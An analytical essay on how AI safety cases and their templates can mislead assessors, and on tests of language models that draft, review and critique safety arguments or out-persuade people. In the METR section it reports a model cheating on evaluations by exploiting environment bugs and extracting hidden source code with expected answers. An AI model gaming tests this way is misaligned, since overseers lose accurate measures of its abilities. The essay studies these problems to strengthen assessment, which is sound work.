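
### One model, two truthful cases

One invented template is for an AI model that might be able to break into computer networks. The drafter may claim "The model lacks this skill" if the model passes under 10% of 200 tasks. Otherwise, the drafter has to write "The developer has not shown that the model lacks this skill".

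The developer's engineers let the model attempt each task ten times. It passed 12 tasks on the first attempt and 30 at least once. The drafter could fill in the template in two ways.

| Field | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The model lacks this skill | The developer has not shown that the model lacks this skill |
| Meaning of "pass" | Success on the first attempt | Success at least once in ten attempts |
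| Result | 12 of 200 tasks (6%) | 30 of 200 tasks (15%) |
| Compared with the 10% limit | Below | Above |
| Evidence | Evaluation report | The same evaluation report |

The results in both versions are true, and both diagrams would be well-formed. The conclusions differ because the template's author never defined "pass".

The better definition depends on what an attacker can do. If one failed attempt would alert the network's defenders, the first-attempt figure may be more relevant. If attackers can easily try again, the ten-attempt figure is more relevant, though even that may be too low for someone who can try a thousand times. A publicly released model will have many users, and some will certainly retry, so the ten-attempt figure seems the more sensible basis for a decision.

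The results also depend on which tasks the testers chose, because the template fixes the number of tasks but not their difficulty. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model with a 6% chance of passing on each attempt would be expected to pass about 46% of the tasks (1 − 0.94¹⁰), or 92 of the 200, at least once in ten attempts. The model passed only 30, so it must be much better at some tasks than at others. If the testers had replaced 15 tasks that it always fails with 15 that it always passes, its first-attempt score would have been 27 out of 200, or 13.5%.

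Even the 6% is not clearly below the limit. If the 200 tasks were a random sample of the attacks that matter, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to just over 10%. The first version too would narrowly fail a template that required the whole interval to be under 10%.

An assessor who asks for the outcome of every attempt can calculate both figures in a few minutes. But the assessor has to know that there was more than one attempt, and the drafter of the first version might have written only "The model passed 12 of 200 tasks".

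### The same problem in a real evaluation

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, met a similar problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave details of the expected answer.

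METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400), but left no data for several informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

If a template required a time horizon below 24 hours, the same tests could support either a pass or a fail. A claim that compared Sol with another model would have the same problem. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours, so Sol ranks slightly below it or far above it depending on how the cheating is counted. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, which makes any comparison in this range unreliable.

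In a safety case that argues that a model lacks a dangerous ability, counting cheating as failure is lenient because it produces the lowest score, though the rule would be strict if the developer wanted to show that the model is good at its job. Finding hidden source code may itself be the kind of ability that worries the assessor. But a model that steals an answer has not shown that it could have worked it out, so counting cheating as success could overstate its other abilities. An assessor needs to see the scores under both rules and the cheating itself.

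METR published all three figures, explained why they differed and said that none was robust, as a good drafter should in this position. It still concluded that the model was not capable of fully automated AI research, but based this on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities.

METR was equally open about the limits on its independence. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions because of that review, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. If a template had a box for "independent external evaluation", a developer could truthfully fill it in with METR's work and leave out that warning.

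### Moves in the claims and their context

A drafter who wants a case to pass can use techniques other than picking a convenient definition. Each technique described here and below can leave a template complete and well-formed. The checks suggested for them are reasonable, but nobody has established how many misleading cases they would catch.

A drafter can weaken the top claim until the evidence supports it. "The model cannot help anyone break into a network" becomes "The model gives attackers no significant help", and then "The model gives attackers no more help than the previous version". An assessor can guard against this by writing down, before reading the case, what would have to be true for the public release to be acceptable. If the drafter's claim falls short of that, the case does not justify the release, even if the argument for the claim is perfect.

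Comparing each model only with the previous version can hide a gradual decline in safety. Lee and colleagues' template for updated models lets the drafter argue that a new version shows no statistically significant decline in safety from the last one. Suppose each version is 5% more likely than the last to help an attacker, and the tests cannot detect so small a change. After ten updates, the model is about 63% more likely to help than the original (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although the claim was true every time. Comparing every new version with one fixed early version would make the drift much easier to detect.

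The drafter can also leave the claim alone and narrow the context node. Lee and colleagues give the example claim that a system is safe when authorised employees use it with text-only inputs from internal data sources. This claim is useful if the company enforces all of those conditions. But a developer could test a model without internet access, state that restriction in a context node and then sell the model with internet access. The claim would be true but would not cover the version being sold.

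Bloomfield and Rushby regard boundaries like this as a common cause of failure in complex systems. They warn that, in AI, a drafter may consider only the algorithm and leave out the people who use it and the service that delivers it. The assessor can compare the conditions in the context nodes with a description of the product that customers will receive, and ask what enforces each condition.

A case can also cover too short a period. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases mostly concern the decision to release a finished model. The developer then argues that the model is safe because nobody found anything wrong with it. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash during tests. An assessor can ask which decisions the developer made differently because of a safety concern. A developer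 who cannot name any probably wrote the case after making the important choices.

### Moves in the structure

A safety case that splits a system into parts can leave out dangerous interactions between them. Lee and colleagues give the example of an argument that the whole system is safe because each layer of protection "independently satisfies its acceptance criteria". Without a further claim about how the layers affect each other, this argument commits the fallacy of composition.

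Suppose an AI service has a filter that lets through 5% of dangerous requests, and a human reviewer who misses 5% of dangerous requests in a separate test. If their failures are independent, one dangerous request in 400 gets past both. If the requests that fool the filter also fool the reviewer, perhaps because they look like ordinary schoolwork, one in 20 does. The case for the filter and the case for the reviewer would be the same in both situations.

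Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers cannot simply assume failures are independent. They also note that a new safety measure can create new hazards, as when a fire suppression system fails. The assessor can check for missing interactions by asking for tests of the assembled system and for a separate claim, with its own evidence, about how the parts behave together.

Feakins and colleagues make a similar objection to dividing the case by stage of development. They criticise a suggestion that developers write a separate "pretraining safety case" covering only the first and longest phase of training. Decisions at that stage, such as which documents about weapons to remove from the training data, affect how much later safeguards have to do. Two teams could each assume that the other had dealt with the problem.

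A drafter can exploit this by spreading a weak step over several modules. Lee and colleagues want developers to build cases from modules that they can update independently, while keeping each one traceable to the overall claim. Suppose the weak step in the network example is the assumption that the 200 tasks resemble real attacks. The testing module cites the threat analysis for this, and the threat analysis states that the testing team chose a representative set of tasks. Neither module gives a reason to believe the assumption. GSN forbids loops, but a program that checks one module at a time would not find this loop.

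Updating modules independently can cause a related problem. The testing module might describe version 3 of the model while the safeguards module describes version 4, so that together they describe a system that never existed, even though each module is accurate.

An assessor can deal with both problems by tracing the most important claim through every module to the evidence. Copying the whole chain onto one page, with the version and date of each item, helps. An assessor has time to do this for only a few claims in a large case, so the drafter should not know in advance which ones. Redrawing the modules can also raise a confidence score, so the assessor should complete this check before looking at any such score.

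### Moves in the evidence and the prose

A template with a box for test evidence does not ensure that the evidence is relevant. Suppose the drafter writes, "Experts spent 1,000 hours trying to misuse the model". This may be true, but it gives only the effort, not the result. Adding that the experts succeeded twice would be more informative, but it still wouldn't establish that criminals with more time would fail.

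Bloomfield and Rushby separate the "measured" claim, about what the testers did and found, from the "useful" claim that someone wants to base on it. The argument has to connect the two, ideally with an accepted theory of why this kind of test supports this kind of conclusion. They think AI evaluation largely lacks such theories, and that methods such as random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) give very low confidence. An assessor can have the drafter write the two claims in separate boxes, and if only an arrow connects them, the argument is missing its warrant.

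A template may also require a list of defeaters, which the drafter can fill with ones that are easy to answer. In the network example, the list could include grading errors and faulty computers but omit the fact that attackers can retry.

The Assurance 2.0 rule against leaving serious doubts unresolved can make drafters more tempted to omit a difficult doubt, because recording it creates work and may delay approval. Assessors can write their own list of doubts before reading the drafter's. A serious doubt that appears only on the assessor's list is worth pursuing, even if the drafter has answered all the others.

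Finally, the drafter can keep the diagram plain and persuade in the text around it. The diagram might include the claim "The model passed 12 of 200 tasks on its first attempt", while the summary on page one might read "Rigorous testing has confirmed that the model lacks any meaningful ability to attack computer networks". A senior official is more likely to read the summary, and the rules for GSN and CAE do not apply to it.

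One check is to mark each sentence of the summary with the claim in the diagram that supports it, and to delete any sentence that has none. This would remove "rigorous" and "any meaningful ability". A stronger safeguard is to have someone other than the drafter write the summary that decision-makers rely on. Bloomfield and Rushby generally expect the evaluators to write a short "sentencing statement", which explains why the system is safe, how confident people should be and how they should use it. Evaluators can slant a summary too, but they usually have less to gain from it.

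Most of these checks require something outside the safety case, such as the raw test results, a description of the finished product or someone else's list of doubts. An assessor who receives only the completed template can find an empty box but would struggle to find most of these faults.

### Redrafting until the case passes

All of this can happen with an honest drafter. Suppose a model has a dangerous skill, and the assessor has an 80% chance of noticing the flaw in any one draft of its safety case. The assessor rejects the first draft. The drafter concludes that the explanation was unclear, rewrites the criticized passage and resubmits the case.

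If each draft had a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of the first five would pass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. For ten drafts it is about 89%. These figures are too high for an assessor who remembers the original objection. They are more realistic if assessors change, or if the new wording makes the old flaw hard to recognise.

The drafter may sincerely believe each version is better than the last. But if the model and the evidence stay the same, the version that passes is likely to be one whose wording or layout happened to hide the flaw. Someone trying to deceive the assessor might have produced the same document, so assessors learn little by asking whether the drafter is honest. Software that produces new drafts with little effort would make the problem worse.

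Redrafting can also be valuable, because a rejection might lead the developer to add a safeguard, run a better test or restrict who can use the model. The assessor needs to know what kind of change the developer made, so the developer should keep every draft and submit it with a list of changes. If only the wording, scope or scoring changed, the assessor has no new reason to accept the claim.

The same selection can happen across an industry. Once a regulator has accepted one company's case, other companies have a good reason to copy it. Bloomfield and Rushby expect companies that have not yet written an AI safety framework to feel "implicit pressure to follow the pattern of existing frameworks". If the first case passed because nobody noticed a gap, other companies may unknowingly copy the gap. A template based on accepted cases could then make the gap part of the standard structure.

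### Filling in the blanks before the results

A regulator could remove many of these opportunities by having the developer fill in every blank except the result before testing starts. In the network example, the developer would record the 200 tasks, the number of attempts, the tools available to the model and how cheating will be treated. It would also record whether the 10% limit applies to the observed score or to the top of the confidence interval.

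Lee and colleagues' template for numerical limits already calls for a formula declared in advance, but this helps an assessor only if someone outside the company holds a copy dated before the tests.

A fixed list of tests would also help when deadlines approach. *Misuse of safety cases* (Weits and Stanghellini, 2019) describes how people in the rail industry gather evidence in the last weeks of a project. In its example, a project has postponed many tests, the safety case is due next month, and the project manager asks which tests are "minimally needed for the safety case". If the developer and the assessor had agreed on a list at the start, all the postponed tests would be needed.

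Weits and Stanghellini label their story as fiction and admit that it is rather black and white, so it cannot establish how common the habit is. But they plausibly attribute the habit to project managers who track simple milestones, such as the case's completion and the assessor's acceptance, because the quality of the safety work is harder to measure. Weits and Stanghellini would rather have safety work produce evidence throughout the project, with the safety case summarizing the results.

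AI developers cannot plan everything in advance. As Lee and colleagues emphasise, people often discover what a model can do only after training it, and testers may not foresee every way it will cheat. The plan should therefore be a minimum. The developer could add tests and alternative ways of scoring, provided it labels them as additions and still reports everything it originally promised. METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are a good example, since readers can see which one follows the standard method.

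A plan that the developer writes alone can still be too easy. The developer might choose simple safeguards to test, or tasks that it knows the model will fail. The assessor should approve the plan and add some tasks that the developer has not seen. Even then, some framing will probably remain, as spin did in preregistered medical trials.

Feakins and colleagues' objection to hard rules has less force here, because a developer can commit to a test plan for one model without other developers having to use it, and can still write its own argument for why the tests matter.

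In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases for frontier training, a stage that Feakins and colleagues think the AI literature neglects. There is no finished model to test when training begins, so the drafter could not choose among its test results. The case would have to rely on tests of earlier models, forecasts of the new model's capabilities, and plans for containing and monitoring it.

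Those plans would also leave details undecided. A developer might promise to stop training if the model passes 10% of the network tasks, but not decide until later how many attempts the model gets.

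## Language models as drafters and reviewers

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can fill in a template's blanks in minutes and produce as many new versions as the drafter wants. Researchers have tested whether such models can write safety arguments, review them and raise objections. Most of the published tests used models released between 2023 and the first half of 2025. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the reported error rates are out of date, but the flaws in the test methods would matter for any model.

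### Filling in GSN templates

*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) summarises work by Odu and colleagues, who used two OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, to turn templates into complete assurance cases. They first rewrote each template as formal rules about its elements and the links between them. They then prompted the models with these rules and compared the text in the resulting boxes with the text of cases that people had written. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) describes the results as "relatively good" but not good enough to certify a critical system without human help.

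Similarity to a human-written safety case is a poor measure of quality. If the person who wrote the infusion pump's case had forgotten the hazard of air bubbles, a model that also left it out would score higher than one that included it. The comparison also cannot show whether the finished case would lead an assessor to accept an unsafe pump.

An earlier attempt by Sivakumar and colleagues, using GPT-4, had moderate success but was limited by the model's incomplete knowledge of the subject. Such gaps are a particular problem with templates because a language model can fill every box with a plausible sentence, leaving no empty box to show the assessor that an engineer has not done the work.

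### Telling machine-written cases from human ones

If machine-written cases had a recognisable structure, assessors could pick them out for closer inspection. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, collected 217 cases generated by GPT-4o and 46 written by people, and trained neural networks to tell the two apart using the text in the boxes and the links between the boxes. The best networks classified about 97% of the 72 test cases correctly.

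That result is weaker than it sounds because 61 of the 72 were machine-written. A program that always answered "machine" would have been right 85% of the time and scored 0.92 on F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. The best networks scored 0.98.

The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to who wrote them. Of the 46 human-written cases, 39 were safety trees for drones in a non-GSN format, while all the machine-written cases used GSN. A network could have done well by recognising drones. The machine-written cases also came without links, so Ikhwantri and Marijan had GPT-4o add them afterwards. They acknowledge that the networks may have detected traces of this step.

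They also conclude that GPT-4o reproduces the content of human-written cases more reliably than their structure. The model's boxes matched 99% of the human boxes in one dataset and 75% in the other, while the links agreed much less often. But their formula pairs the most similar boxes without requiring a minimum similarity, so a high match rate may only mean that GPT-4o wrote enough boxes. The averages fit this explanation, since GPT-4o wrote more boxes than the human authors in the first dataset (about 16 against 12) and fewer in the second (17 against 24).

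Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would show only who or what wrote a safety argument, not whether it is sound. A language model can write a sound argument, and the Nimrod's disastrous safety case was written without a language model.

### NASA's review of the evidence

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), Mallory Graydon, who had earlier found counterexamples to confidence scores, and her NASA colleague Sarah Lehman examined whether scientific evidence supported the enthusiasm for using language models in this way. They found 14 works on the subject. Seven proposed using the models to write arguments or parts of them, six to suggest defeaters, and four to translate arguments into a formal language; some proposed more than one use. Only eight described a test of whether the idea worked.

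Some tests quizzed models on facts such as how many elements a GSN diagram has. The answers are in online manuals, and knowing them does not make anyone good at arguing that an aircraft is safe. Other tests checked whether a model could reproduce something a person had written. In one, a model had to find defeaters for 58 propositions in an argument about CERN's Large Hadron Collider, and it fully identified more than half of the known defeaters. A third kind of test compared models or prompts, usually by checking their output against similar human-written answers.

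Graydon and Lehman point out that the human answers appeared in papers published before the models' training ended, so a model might have been reproducing text from its training data. The examples were also small academic ones that left out much of what real certification requires. They conclude that there was no evidence of an ability that would carry over to a full safety argument in any field.

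This was a fair judgement in May 2025, but a lack of evidence does not mean the models cannot do the work, and newer models may well do better. To show that they do, researchers would need unpublished safety cases with known flaws, which few companies are willing to share.

The review also explains why fluent text is a special hazard in assurance. Graydon and Lehman searched Google for safety cases for "PES", which presumably meant programmable electronic systems. Google's AI-generated summary expanded it as "Personal Protective Equipment". The summary gave a reasonable list of the parts of a safety case, including claims, evidence and argument, then discussed masks and gloves. A reader who knew the form of a safety case but not the subject might have missed the error.

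Graydon and Lehman apply Harry Frankfurt's definition of "bullshit", speech produced without regard for whether it is true, to language models. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to avoid it, a language model reproduces patterns from its training data, which may not apply to an unusual system. The label fits a model working from memory better than one that can open the test reports and check each claim against them. Their other argument, which applies to both, is that people have to supervise a model that writes the safety case, and supervising is a different task from writing. Nobody knows how well engineers do it, and they may be tempted to skip the hard thinking once they have a finished document.

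They also ask what a language model should be compared with. If it has learned useful patterns of argument, engineers could use a list of those patterns instead. If it has learned common defeaters, a checklist might work as well and would be easier to verify.

### Language models as judges

Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as reviewers. The models reviewed four published GSN cases, covering a self-driving system, a lane-keeping system, a messaging server and a pump that lets patients control their own painkillers. In each review, the model applied one of the GSN standard's four review criteria, which range from understanding the argument to criticising it. The researchers used three kinds of prompt and ran each combination five times, producing 960 reviews.

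The models rated each case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed), and their average ratings all fell between 2.5 and 3.75. But they did not agree on which cases deserved which rating. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance, their agreement ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and was below zero in nine of the 12 comparisons. A drafter who could choose which model's review to attach to a case could therefore pick a flattering one.

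The pump's published diagram has two goals labeled G3. One is that overinfusion (giving the patient too much) is mitigated, and it has no support beneath it. The other is that underinfusion is mitigated, and it does have support. DeepSeek-R1 found the gap beneath the first goal and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. Gemini 2.0 Flash confused the two goals and reported that both lacked support.

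All four models sometimes missed duplicate labels and goals with nothing beneath them, which ordinary software can find every time. Their reviews were still most useful on form. One co-author rated every review for usefulness, from 1 (totally useful) to 5 (not useful). The best average was 1.55 for checks on form and 2.7 for criticism of the argument, which is where an assessor most needs help.

The models also flagged references to outside documents that they had not been given. Yu and colleagues count these as false alarms because the developers would have the documents. But an assessor without those documents should raise the same objection.

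No list of the cases' true flaws existed, so Yu and colleagues could not measure how many the models missed. They also did not include a case written to mislead, which would have been a harder test, especially if the drafter had access to the reviewing model. The drafter could then revise the case until the model flagged no more problems, and the assessor would learn little by running the same model again.

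### Machine-generated defeaters

Suggesting objections may be a safer job for a language model than approving a case. Gohar and colleagues tried using language models this way in 2024 with CoDefeater, a method that does not depend on a particular notation. Shahandashti and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo formal rules for eliminative argumentation, which builds confidence by removing doubts, and used the model to find defeaters such as software bugs and environmental risks. Rohlinger and colleagues describe CoDefeater's success as preliminary.

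The most practical test so far is in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025). Torin Viger and colleagues at the University of Toronto and elsewhere used a language model to generate 171 defeaters for two industrial cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and the other for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. About 52% of the defeaters gave concrete information about what was wrong, where and why, and only about 5% were beyond repair. Eight practitioners also used the tool while working on cases, and added about 32% of its suggestions. In that study, about 23% of the defeaters came only from the practitioners and 30% only from the model.

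Viger argues that a model's mistakes are less dangerous when it reviews a safety argument, because a false objection creates needless doubt rather than false confidence. An engineer wastes an afternoon looking for a battery fault that doesn't exist, but trusting an invented test result may put a patient at risk.

This is right about each objection but less convincing about the list as a whole. A drafter who has answered forty machine-generated objections may feel that the search is complete, even if none of them concerned the weak battery. Viger recommends using the model to support a human search rather than replace it, which would reduce this risk if people still searched first themselves.

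Someone also has to decide which suggestions are good. Rohlinger and colleagues reanalysed the ratings that two experts had given to Viger's defeaters. The experts scored each part of a defeater as absent, generic or specific. When they judged the reasons given for the cruise-control defeaters, they agreed on 42 of 75, or 56%. Two people assigning the same mix of scores at random would have agreed on about 57%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

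(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), or about −0.02. For the other parts of the defeaters it ranged from 0.15 to 0.44, which is only slight to moderate agreement. Kappa tends to be low when most scores are the same, as they were here, but agreement on 56% of three-level ratings is still poor.

Rohlinger and colleagues responded by training software on the defeaters where the two experts agreed. It reached an average F1 score of 0.84 and rated more consistently than the experts did. But consistent ratings can still be wrong, and the software learned from the easier examples. It also rates how well a doubt is expressed, not whether the doubt is true, such as whether the pump really stops late.

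### Bloomfield and the "worse" report

Robin Bloomfield, a co-inventor of Assurance 2.0, gave a talk in 2025 on whether AI would write better assurance cases than people do. The slides, Bloomfield (2025), *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, include the question "Why did I prefer the “worse” safety report?" and later repeat it about a safety case. They do not identify the documents he compared, explain what was worse about one of them, or answer the question. They also do not say that AI wrote either document, so the question is not evidence about language models. It does suggest that a leading expert can notice himself preferring the weaker of two documents.

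Elsewhere in the talk, Bloomfield describes AI as "articulate and persuasive, beguiling". His main concern is the effect on the people who would otherwise have done the work. Some of the struggle of writing a safety case is the drudgery of handling complex documents, and automating that would be welcome. But people also learn how a system works by struggling with its safety case, so a tool that removes both kinds of struggle could improve the document while leaving the team knowing less about the system.

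He also reports small experiments, including one in which Google's Gemini Pro translated 285 real safety claims into a simple formal language and then back into English. The result matched the original directly for 101 claims and kept the meaning of another 148, but changed or lost the meaning of the other 36, or 13%. In one case, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities". More serious losses included a clause specifying that something was "necessary to support safe operations".

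Translating back into English can also hide a mistake. Suppose the original text says only that someone performed a threat assessment, but the model records that the assessment "is adequate". The English version will repeat that claim, so a checker who only compares the two translations with each other will not notice that the model added it.

In another experiment, Bloomfield asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro to find defeaters in a report from a project called HARDENS. The lists overlapped, but each included types of problem that the other lacked. Neither included the defeater he considered most important, although they found the general class it belonged to. He used the fish-tagging method to estimate the total number of defeaters from the overlap. From lists of about 40, he got a total of about 70, but he calls the estimate speculative. Models trained on similar data may miss the same problems,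 which would make the true total higher.

Bloomfield found the dialogue with the models useful for his own understanding, but also "somewhat addictive". He warned that it can displace actual thinking, or produce so many possible defeaters that the key ones are hard to pick out.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose testing people's understanding directly. They argue that a good safety case used to be enough to show that its writers understood the system, but that AI-generated documents can look coherent without anyone understanding them. They want the decision-maker to write a "Personal Understanding Statement", backed by evidence that they can explain, reason with, challenge and revise the safety argument, and predict what would happen in new situations. The decision-maker should also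 list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

Barrett and colleagues worked through the method for an imaginary robot company and devised suitable tests, but have not yet tried them on anyone. The idea is promising because a polished document is little help in answering an unexpected question. For example, an assessor could ask the person responsible for the pump's safety argument what happens when the battery runs low, and someone who had only approved a model's text might not know.

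### Persuasion by conversation

A model that is better at persuading than at engineering would be a dangerous drafter. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The systems included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the results are more recent than most tests of safety-case tools.

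In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI, and they compared each persuader's effect with that of a chat about an unrelated topic.

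| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters coached on the AI that beat them | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

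The AI's lead seems to have come mostly from how much information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, its factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

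The number of checkable claims seemed to matter more than their accuracy. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the partner had made things up.

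When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a regulator might approve a product the day after reading its safety case, before the effect has faded.

None of the experiments involved safety cases or assessors. Participants were members of the public discussing politics or a charity with a stranger, and they had no duty to find flaws. Professional assessors have more time, can demand evidence, and usually know more about the topic. Their knowledge may help a little, since AI's lead was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the topic and 7.0 among those who knew less.

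### How much a diagram would take away

GSN and CAE would remove some of the AI's opportunities to persuade, most obviously through tone, but tone does not seem to have been its main strength. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for those words and for hedges did not reduce its lead. Removing adjectives from its safety case would therefore probably leave it with most of its advantage.

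An assessor can also study a finished diagram alone and notice that an answer is missing. In a conversation, the AI could answer each doubt before the assessor had thought about it for long. This protection lasts only until the assessor sends questions to the developer, who can use a model to write long, confident replies within minutes. Requiring the developer to answer by changing the diagram or adding evidence would preserve more of the benefit.

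Tailoring also becomes harder, because several assessors with different concerns may read the same diagram. The drafter could still give the model a regulator's past decisions and ask for a case that suits that regulator. Hackenburg and colleagues did not separate the effect of tailoring from that of supplying more information, so it is unclear how much less persuasive a case would be with less tailoring.

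GSN and CAE do almost nothing to stop a drafter from choosing which facts to include. A model can leave out the late stop as easily as a human drafter can, and it can search far more combinations of facts and definitions. If the assessor uses a confidence score, the model could draw a hundred layouts of the same argument and submit the one with the highest score.

A writer can also still make a large number of claims, because GSN doesn't limit how many boxes a case can have. Yu and colleagues cite an air traffic control case that may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. If readers treat a large number of claims as a sign of a strong argument, which is one possible explanation Hackenburg and colleagues give, a diagram with hundreds of supported boxes could be very persuasive. But a diagram also makes the claims easy to count and check one by one, which the participants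 in a fast conversation could hardly do.

This suggests that a limit on length might curb persuasion more than a rule about notation would. The limited AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, although it still shifted people's views by nearly ten points. A regulator could cap the number of claims in the main argument and require the full test records separately. Without those records, the drafter could use the cap as an excuse to leave out bad results.

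These are inferences from political conversations, and a direct test could prove them wrong. There seems to be no published experiment in which a strong model drafts flawed structured safety cases and assessors decide whether to accept them. Researchers could take several systems, some safe and some with a known serious fault, and have the same model write a case for each in prose and in GSN. They could tell the model either to inform the assessors or to win their approval, and give only some assessors the raw test records. If structure limits persuasion, assessors should accept fewer faulty systems when they read GSN. If it only moves the persuasion elsewhere, GSN should help assessors catch flaws visible in the diagram, but those without the records should still miss the test the model left out.
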